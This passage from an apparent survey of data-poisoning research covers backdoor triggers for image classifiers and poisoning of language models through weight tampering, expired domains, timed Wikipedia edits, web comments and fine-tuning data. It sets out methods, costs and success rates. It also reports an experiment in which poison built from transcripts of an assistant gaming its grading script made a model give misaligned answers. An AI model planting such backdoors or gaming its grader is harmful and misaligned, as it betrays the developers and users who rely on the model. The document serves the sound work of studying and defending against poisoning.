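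The satellite test covers the case where the public model is a poor match for the victim's data. Li and colleagues compared ordinary CLIP with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on satellite images and captions. The table gives success rates at a 5% poison rate, with pixel changes of at most 8/255.

| Trigger | Content erased? | All classes, CLIP | All classes, satellite version | One wrong class, CLIP | One wrong class, satellite version |
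|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | No | 91.6% | 91.6% | 69.2% | 69.2% |
| BadNets | Yes | 92.1% | 95.2% | 66.1% | 83.7% |
| Blended | No | 79.8% | 79.8% | 32.9% | 32.9% |
| Blended | Yes | 80.5% | 90.4% | 33.8% | 52.6% |
| CLIP, target class | No | 86.0% | 91.7% | 72.2% | 82.3% |
| CLIP, target class | Yes | 96.2% | 99.0% | 71.9% | 86.5% |
| CLIP, contrast | No | 89.8% | 93.7% | 58.5% | 73.5% |
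| CLIP, contrast | Yes | 96.1% | 98.9% | 71.7% | 83.3% |

With images from one wrong class, erasing with ordinary CLIP helped only the contrast pattern. It made almost no difference to two of the other triggers and slightly weakened BadNets. Erasing with the satellite version of CLIP improved all four triggers. Larger pixel changes partly made up for the mismatch. With ordinary CLIP and a limit of 16/255, BadNets with erasing reached 79.1%.

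The satellite version may have had an unfair advantage. The victim's photographs came from a benchmark common in this field, so the people who fine-tuned CLIP could have used some of the same images. An attacker whose victim has private satellite photographs might gain less.

Erasing sometimes weakened the triggers in the domain tests too. On CIFAR-100, when the poison came from ImageNet and the victim used a small network, MobileNet-V2, both CLIP triggers worked slightly better without erasing.

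### The class names

The attacker still needs to know the victim's classes. Erasing and the target-class pattern both require a caption for every class, including those for which the attacker has no images. Only the contrast pattern works without these captions. Li and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker has general knowledge of the class labels but knows nothing about the victim's model or training.

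This requirement is easy to meet when the classes are common animals or road signs. It's much harder to meet in a face recognition system, where the classes are private individuals. A user of such a system may not know who the other people are, and CLIP has probably never seen captioned photographs of most of them. Li and colleagues didn't test incomplete or wrong lists of names. An approximate list might be enough for erasing, because the attacker only needs to hide what an image shows.

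### A trigger for the space between classes

Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *The Eminence in Shadow*, designed a trigger without using class names. They start from a network's feature space, where images of each class form a cluster and few training images lie between clusters. If the trigger moves every image into one of these nearly empty regions, a handful of poisoned images may be enough to determine which label the victim's model gives the whole region.

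The attacker mixes a pattern φ into each image at a fixed strength, choosing φ to minimise the average distance between the features of two such images on a surrogate network. Because the images come from many classes, the point where their features gather should not belong to any of those classes. The attacker designs φ without considering the target class, then chooses that class when labelling the poisoned images.

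Feng and colleagues support this with a proof about a simplified learner. Suppose the target class starts behind another class by at most ε in the region, and each of k poisoned images adds μ to its score on average. If kμ/2 exceeds ε, the target class pulls ahead, and the probability that it doesn't shrinks exponentially as k grows. The proof assumes that the poisoned images' effects are independent and that the training loss has a single well-defined minimum. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this last assumption is strong, and deep networks don't satisfy it.

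In the experiments, the poison rate was 0.01%, or five images for CIFAR-10. The paper compares attackers with three levels of knowledge. The table averages results over three datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet), three networks of each type, and both clean-label and mislabelled poison.

| Attacker | Data for designing the trigger | Surrogate's architecture | Success on convolutional networks | Success on transformers |
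|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge | The victim's | Same as the victim's | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Partial knowledge | From the same distribution | Different | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| No knowledge | Public or synthetic | Different | 99.9% | 93.3% |

Nearly every attack on convolutional networks succeeded, so those results can't show how much the attacker's knowledge matters. Attacks on transformers succeeded less often, which makes differences easier to see. Changing the surrogate's architecture lowered success by about 4.5 points, and losing access to the victim's kind of data lowered it by only another 1.3. The second comparison isolates its variable better, because both attackers used a ResNet-34 surrogate.

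The 1.3 points are hard to interpret without knowing what the substitute data were. Feng and colleagues describe the third attacker as relying on publicly available surrogates and synthetic data, but they don't name a data set or an image generator. In describing the experiments, they mention only the difference in architecture. The published code, NESA-Lab's *Eminence*, leaves the user to supply the surrogate data set. If the substitute for CIFAR-10 was another collection of small everyday photographs, the result is much weaker evidence of what outsiders can do than if the substitute was generated images or satellite photographs.

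A separate test varied how many images the attacker used to optimise the pattern. When that number was 5% of the size of the victim's training set, the attack succeeded 90% to 92.5% of the time. At 15% to 20%, it succeeded at least 99.5% of the time. The test limited only the images used to optimise the pattern, so the surrogate may have trained on many more.

On Tiny-ImageNet, the convolutional networks' accuracy on clean images fell by 2 to 8 points, although only ten of the 100,000 training images were poisoned. Ten images are unlikely to lower accuracy that much, so the clean and poisoned models may have differed in some other way. The tables also omit the trigger's success rate on an unpoisoned model, so, as with Narcissus, the pattern alone may account for some of the success.

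### Image generators

An attacker who knows that the victim trains on images of birds could also use an image generator to make thousands of substitute images, train a surrogate on them, and add the trigger to some of them. Unlike Narcissus, this attack would not require real images of the target class.

Two recent papers instead use generators to deliver the poison. In *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025), the attacker trains a diffusion model, a common type of image generator, on images that include a trigger in one class. A victim who later uses the model to enlarge a training set gets images of that class that already contain the trigger, and trains a classifier on them. The attacker never has to send the victim a poisoned image. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026) describes a related attack on generators, which also produced classifiers with backdoors in tests on CIFAR-10 and two other image data sets.

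These attacks can work even if victims keep all their real data private, because the poison arrives through the generator. But the attacker needs data to train that generator, and the victim has to choose it. Neither attack shows how well generated images could replace real ones for designing poison. To measure that, researchers could use the same method to make poison twice, once with generated images and once with real images from the victim's source, and test both on the same victim.

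## Language models trained on text the attacker cannot see, 2020 to 2026

An attacker can tamper with a pre-trained language model before the victim fine-tunes it, or put poisoned text among the billions of web pages used to pre-train it. In both cases the attacker usually cannot see the rest of the training data.

### Tampering with a model before fine-tuning

In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) studied an attacker who publishes a copy of BERT with altered parameters. A victim downloads it and fine-tunes every layer on clean data, for example to detect toxic posts. The attacker wants the finished classifier to label any post that contains one of five rare letter combinations as non-toxic.

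Weight poisoning differs from data poisoning in that the attacker adds nothing to the victim's training set. But the attacker faces a similar two-level problem, because the backdoor has to survive training on data the attacker may never see. Kurita and colleagues therefore compared an attacker who has the victim's fine-tuning data with one who has only proxy data, taken from another source for a similar task.

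The attacker uses these data to predict how fine-tuning will change the model. Write L_B for a loss that is low when the backdoor works, and L_F for the loss on the fine-tuning data or the proxy. The attacker minimises

L_B(θ) + λ max(0, −∇L_B(θ) · ∇L_F(θ)),

where ∇ marks a gradient and λ sets the weight of the second term. The product of the gradients is negative when a fine-tuning step would raise L_B, so the second term penalises parameters from which fine-tuning would start to erase the backdoor. Beforehand, the attacker also gives the triggers the internal representation of words typical of the desired label, such as "great" for favourable reviews. Fine-tuning hardly changes this representation, because the triggers almost never occur in the victim's data.

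The table shows how often the trigger flipped the label. In the last column, the victim fine-tuned with larger steps and smaller batches, which erases more of the backdoor.

| Task | Attacker's data | Plain backdoor training | Full method | Full method, harsher fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | The victim's | 100% | 100% | 63.1% |
| | IMDb film reviews | 14.5% | 100% | 52.8% |
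| | Yelp reviews | 100% | 100% | 50.0% |
| | Amazon reviews | 100% | 100% | 55.8% |
| Toxic posts | The victim's | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |
| | Jigsaw comments | 74.2% | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| | Twitter posts | 79.5% | 100% | 91.3% |
| Spam | The victim's | 97.1% | 57.8% | Not tested |
| | Lingspam emails | 97.3% | 60.5% | Not tested |

With ordinary fine-tuning, the full method succeeded so often on the first two tasks that the results can hardly show how much the missing data reduced its success. With harsher fine-tuning, the loss was 7 to 13 points on sentiment and 9 to 18 on toxicity. A proxy dataset on the same subject as the victim's data isn't always the best one. IMDb and the victim's data both consist of film reviews, yet plain training on IMDb did far worse than on Yelp or Amazon.

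On spam, the flip rate was no lower with the proxy than with the victim's data, but the proxy attack did much more damage to the filter. The filter's score on ordinary mail, out of 100, stayed at 98.8 when the attacker had the victim's data and fell to 68.8 with the proxy. A victim would probably notice that drop and discard the model. As with images from a different domain, a poor match between the data sets can hurt an attack more than its success rate shows.

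### What outsiders know about a web corpus

An attacker who wants to poison a language model's pretraining data knows roughly where the text comes from. Developers draw heavily on Wikipedia and on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They then remove duplicates and low-quality pages, and may add private data. An outsider can therefore download much of the raw text but doesn't know which pages end up in the final training set.

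Attackers sometimes know where a victim's training data will come from. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined ten image datasets that their maintainers publish as lists of web addresses with captions or names. Each user downloads the images separately. When a domain's registration lapses, an attacker can buy it and serve different images from the listed addresses. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images.

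This attacker can't change the captions but can read all of them and download most of the other images, so it is nearly data-aware. Carlini and colleagues simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, made a model give a chosen image the wrong label in 60% of attempts.

An attacker and a victim who download images from the same public list at different times may get different data. Of 3.3 million images in a collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million files were identical to the originals. Many of the changes may have been harmless, such as resizing.

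Attackers can time malicious edits to Wikipedia so that they enter training data. Volunteers usually revert such edits quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots, and an edit made just before a snapshot remains in it even after volunteers revert the article. Carlini and colleagues could predict when the snapshot would reach a given article, mostly to within half an hour. They estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles if nothing limited the number of edits. The attacker needs no information about the rest of the corpus.

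Some of these attacks have since become harder. Maintainers of six image collections now publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each image, and a popular download tool can reject files that don't match. The check also rejects images with harmless changes, so it would discard 1.8 million of the 2.9 million images from the 2018 collection that are still online. Three large collections released after the first version of the paper came without fingerprints. The defence doesn't work for Common Crawl because there is no trusted original to compare against.

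In 2023, Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used expired domains for poisoning. Some opponents of AI have since tried other methods. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) records 151 data-poisoning actions and 64 that trap web crawlers, most of them involving tools that generate text or code. The people discussing these tools don't know whether the output reaches any model. In 11 threads, people asserted that it passes the developers' filters, and in 16 they expected the filters to remove it.

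Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how likely an attacker is to get text into a training corpus by posting comments on other people's websites. They worked with archived pages and posted nothing on live sites. Of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, 3.4% had comments. Text extraction kept 72% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages holding them passed the filters used for Dolma 3, an open training corpus. Multiplying these three rates gives an attempt on a random page about a 0.13% chance of success. An attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the corpus.

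The Dolma 3 filters are public, so an attacker can test text on them in advance, much as attackers on image models test poison on a surrogate model. A developer with different filters may keep more or less of that text. Graf and colleagues also considered advertisements, but these do not work because the pages Common Crawl stores do not include their text.

### A near-constant number of documents

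Researchers had usually measured poison as a percentage of the training corpus, which made large models look safe because even 0.1% of their training text is an enormous amount. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage. They trained 72 models from scratch on text with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents inserted at random places.

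Larger models were trained on more text, at about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. The two smallest were also trained on half and on double that amount.

| Parameters | Tokens of training text | Share made up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

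Souly and colleagues designed the backdoor to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document began with an excerpt of ordinary public text, followed by the trigger and random tokens. They measured success by comparing the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict. They counted a rise of 50 as noticeable damage.

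With either 250 or 500 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size. With 100, the attack failed. The largest model was not protected by its additional clean text, even though it had over 20 times as much as the smallest at the standard ratio of training text to model size.

An attacker could design these documents without seeing the clean text or using a surrogate model. In these experiments, the same few hundred documents worked whatever else the model was trained on, unlike in the feature-selection problem behind the separation theorem, where the best poison differs from one sample to the next. But the experiments varied the amount of clean text much more than its kind, so they give less evidence about an attacker who misjudges what kind of text the victim uses.

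Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point on a mixture of clean and poisoned text. They made the poison from the validation set of Pythia's training collection, in effect a substitute that did not overlap with the training data. Poison rates ranged from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed.

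The number of poisoned examples needed depends partly on how densely they are packed into training batches. When batches consisted entirely of poison, the language switch took about four batches, or some 4,000 examples. Dense packing is inefficient, and Souly and colleagues think this is because a model needs a certain number of separate training steps on the poison. For some behaviours, 250 documents may not be enough.

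In a third set of experiments, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that normally refuses harmful requests, to comply when a trigger was present. Increasing the harmless instruction data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples required. But for every poisoned example, the training set also contained a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal, which showed the model what the trigger changed. An outside attacker can't count on the victim to include these matching examples.

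The attack's success also depends on the order of the data, which the attacker can't see either. When all the poison came at the beginning of fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success almost to zero. Later training that turns a model into an assistant also removed the backdoors planted in pre-training.

### Why a rare trigger is an easy case

Clean text can't contradict poison about a trigger that nobody else writes, an advantage that most other aims lack. Suppose 250 poisoned documents praise a company that 10,000 clean documents also discuss. The poison makes up 2.4% of the documents about the company, and about 0.12% if the clean corpus grows twentyfold. If the poison instead concerns a string that occurs nowhere else, it makes up 100% of the documents about that string in both cases. Similarly, legitimate mail couldn't counteract poison aimed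 at words it never contained.

The advantage disappears when the attacker wants to change a model's behaviour in general. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-3, without using a trigger, on answers from a model instructed to favour Catholicism. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had about the same effect as one of 4,000 and 6,000. Because doubling the poison did not strengthen the attack when the clean data also doubled, this attacker would need to know the size of the victim's data set.

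When an attacker only wants to make a model worse, a fixed amount of poison does less harm in a larger corpus. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on text with a controlled share of poison and measured perplexity on clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of the poison rate. They prove that under standard smoothness assumptions the power should be 2, in which case ten times as much clean text would cut the damage from the same poison about a hundredfold. The powers they measured were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time.

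Opinions on a narrow subject may fall in between. Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favoured one of two rival companies, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often each model preferred that company in new comparisons. They report poison as a share of tokens, but readers can calculate the number of poison tokens because the models were trained on 40 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Poison rate | Poison tokens | Shift towards the favoured company |
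|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 points |

The shift follows the number of poison tokens much more closely than the poison rate. At a 0.01% rate, the larger model shifted about twice as far as the smaller one. Ordinary text may contain too few direct comparisons of two companies to counteract the poison, or larger models may learn more from each example. After clean instruction training, however, the larger model's shift fell to only 2 to 3 points at every poison rate.

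More complex actions seem harder to plant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tests whether poisoned pre-training data can cause a model that writes computer commands to insert an attacker's payload. One test used a poison rate of 0.1% and put a rare string at a random place in the prompt. The backdoor worked in 3.1% of attempts on a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 0.8% on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. After instruction training, the rates were 2.0% and 8.7%. Souly and colleagues reliably made models produce gibberish at far lower poison rates, though the two experiments differ in many ways besides the behaviour.

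A developer may process text in ways an attacker can't foresee, so simple triggers are not always the safer choice. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the signal from poison meant to cause gibberish, but about two-thirds of the false claims about companies survived.

### Clean data that strengthens the poison

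In the experiments so far, clean data either made little difference or weakened the poison, but it can also strengthen the poison. Clarke and colleagues' German backdoor hardly worked until they added clean lists of numbers. They also held the poison fixed and varied the clean data in several other settings.

In one experiment, 600 poisoned examples showed "Michael" asking for a bird species and getting a name that has been out of use since the 19th century. After training on only these examples, Qwen3-8B gave 19th-century-style answers to 8% of unrelated questions that mentioned Michael. Adding 20,000 clean examples, in which other users got bird names still in use, raised this to 72%. Clarke and colleagues warn that the language model judging the style was lenient, but answers to questions that mentioned other names rarely showed the style.

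An experiment with handwritten digits shows which clean data matter. The poison was 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the label "7". The researchers then put the patch on the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, which were not in the poison.

| Clean images added | Patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s classified as 7 |
|---|---|
| None | 9.8% |
| 9,000 of the digits 0 to 4 | 60.5% |
| 9,000 of the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 | 6.2% |

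Clean versions of the poisoned digits linked the label "7" to the patch, as the clean lists had linked German to the name. Clean images of the other digits provided no such contrast between patched and unpatched versions of the same digit. The backdoor almost always worked on patched digits from 0 to 4, with or without clean data, so an attacker who tested the poison only on the digits it contained would have missed the difference.

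Clarke and colleagues also varied how closely the clean data matched the poison. The poison made up 20% of each mixture and came from transcripts in which an assistant exploits flaws in how its work is graded. The trigger was an instruction in these transcripts telling the assistant that its only goal is to pass the grading script. The researchers measured how often the fine-tuned model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions under the same instruction.

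| Clean data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None (poison only) | 6.7% |
| Ordinary answers to the same kind of task | 15.7% |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 9.7% |
| Programming tasks | 8.8% |
| Science and logic questions | 7.6% |
| School mathematics problems | 6.0% |

The untrained model gave such answers 4.3% of the time, so some of the smaller differences may be noise. The German backdoor depended more on the match. Replacing all the clean lists of numbers with Alpaca data reduced its rate from 34% to zero, and replacing half of them reduced it to 28% or 10%, depending on who wrote the Alpaca answers.

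Their regression model gives a rough idea of how well an attacker would have to predict the clean data. Write n_p and n_c for the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q for how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). The share of the intended behaviour that appears when the trigger is present in ordinary conversation is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

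The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists attributing the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues take a to be much smaller than c, because a name is only a small part of a prompt. With their illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, the formula gives these results:

| Match (q) | 1,000 clean examples | 100,000 clean examples |
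|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 76% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 69% |
| 0.01 | 4% | 37% |
| 0 | 3% | 3% |

If the victim has plenty of clean data, a loose match does nearly as well as a perfect one, so the attacker would need to guess only the kind of task, not the actual examples. With little clean data, a wrong guess makes the attack fail. The formula is a simplification and leaves out at least one limit found in the experiments. When poison became so rare that an average training batch contained less than one poisoned example, adding clean data weakened the backdoor again.

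With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B began to answer Michael in German at about 500 poisoned lists. The later experiments therefore support the conclusion of Souly and colleagues that an attack needs some minimum number of poisoned examples, but not their conclusion that the clean data hardly matter. The results may differ because Souly and colleagues always included the contrasting examples in their fine-tuning data, while Clarke and colleagues sometimes left them out.

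*SilentCall* (2026) studies a backdoor that makes an AI agent use a tool without the user's knowledge, and varies the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. Its 161 training runs on Qwen3-4B used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, but it commonly did with about 1,000 or more. The number of clean examples varied only fourfold, so this is a weaker test of dilution by clean data than the one by Souly and colleagues.

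The amount of clean data did affect whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When clean examples at least matched poisoned ones in number, 31 of the 36 models with a working backdoor produced the backdoor behavior on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the behavior was more likely to appear in ordinary use. An attacker who doesn't know the size of a small fine-tuning set could therefore supply too few poisoned examples to work, or so many that the victim notices.

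None of these experiments compared poison made with the victim's clean data against the same kind of poison made with other clean data. They do show that an attacker's private test can mislead, either because effective poison looks useless in it or because poison that passes it later fails when mixed with unrelated data. The victim is in a better position because it holds the clean data and can test a suspicious contribution together with them. Clarke and colleagues point out that testing the contribution alone could miss the backdoor entirely.
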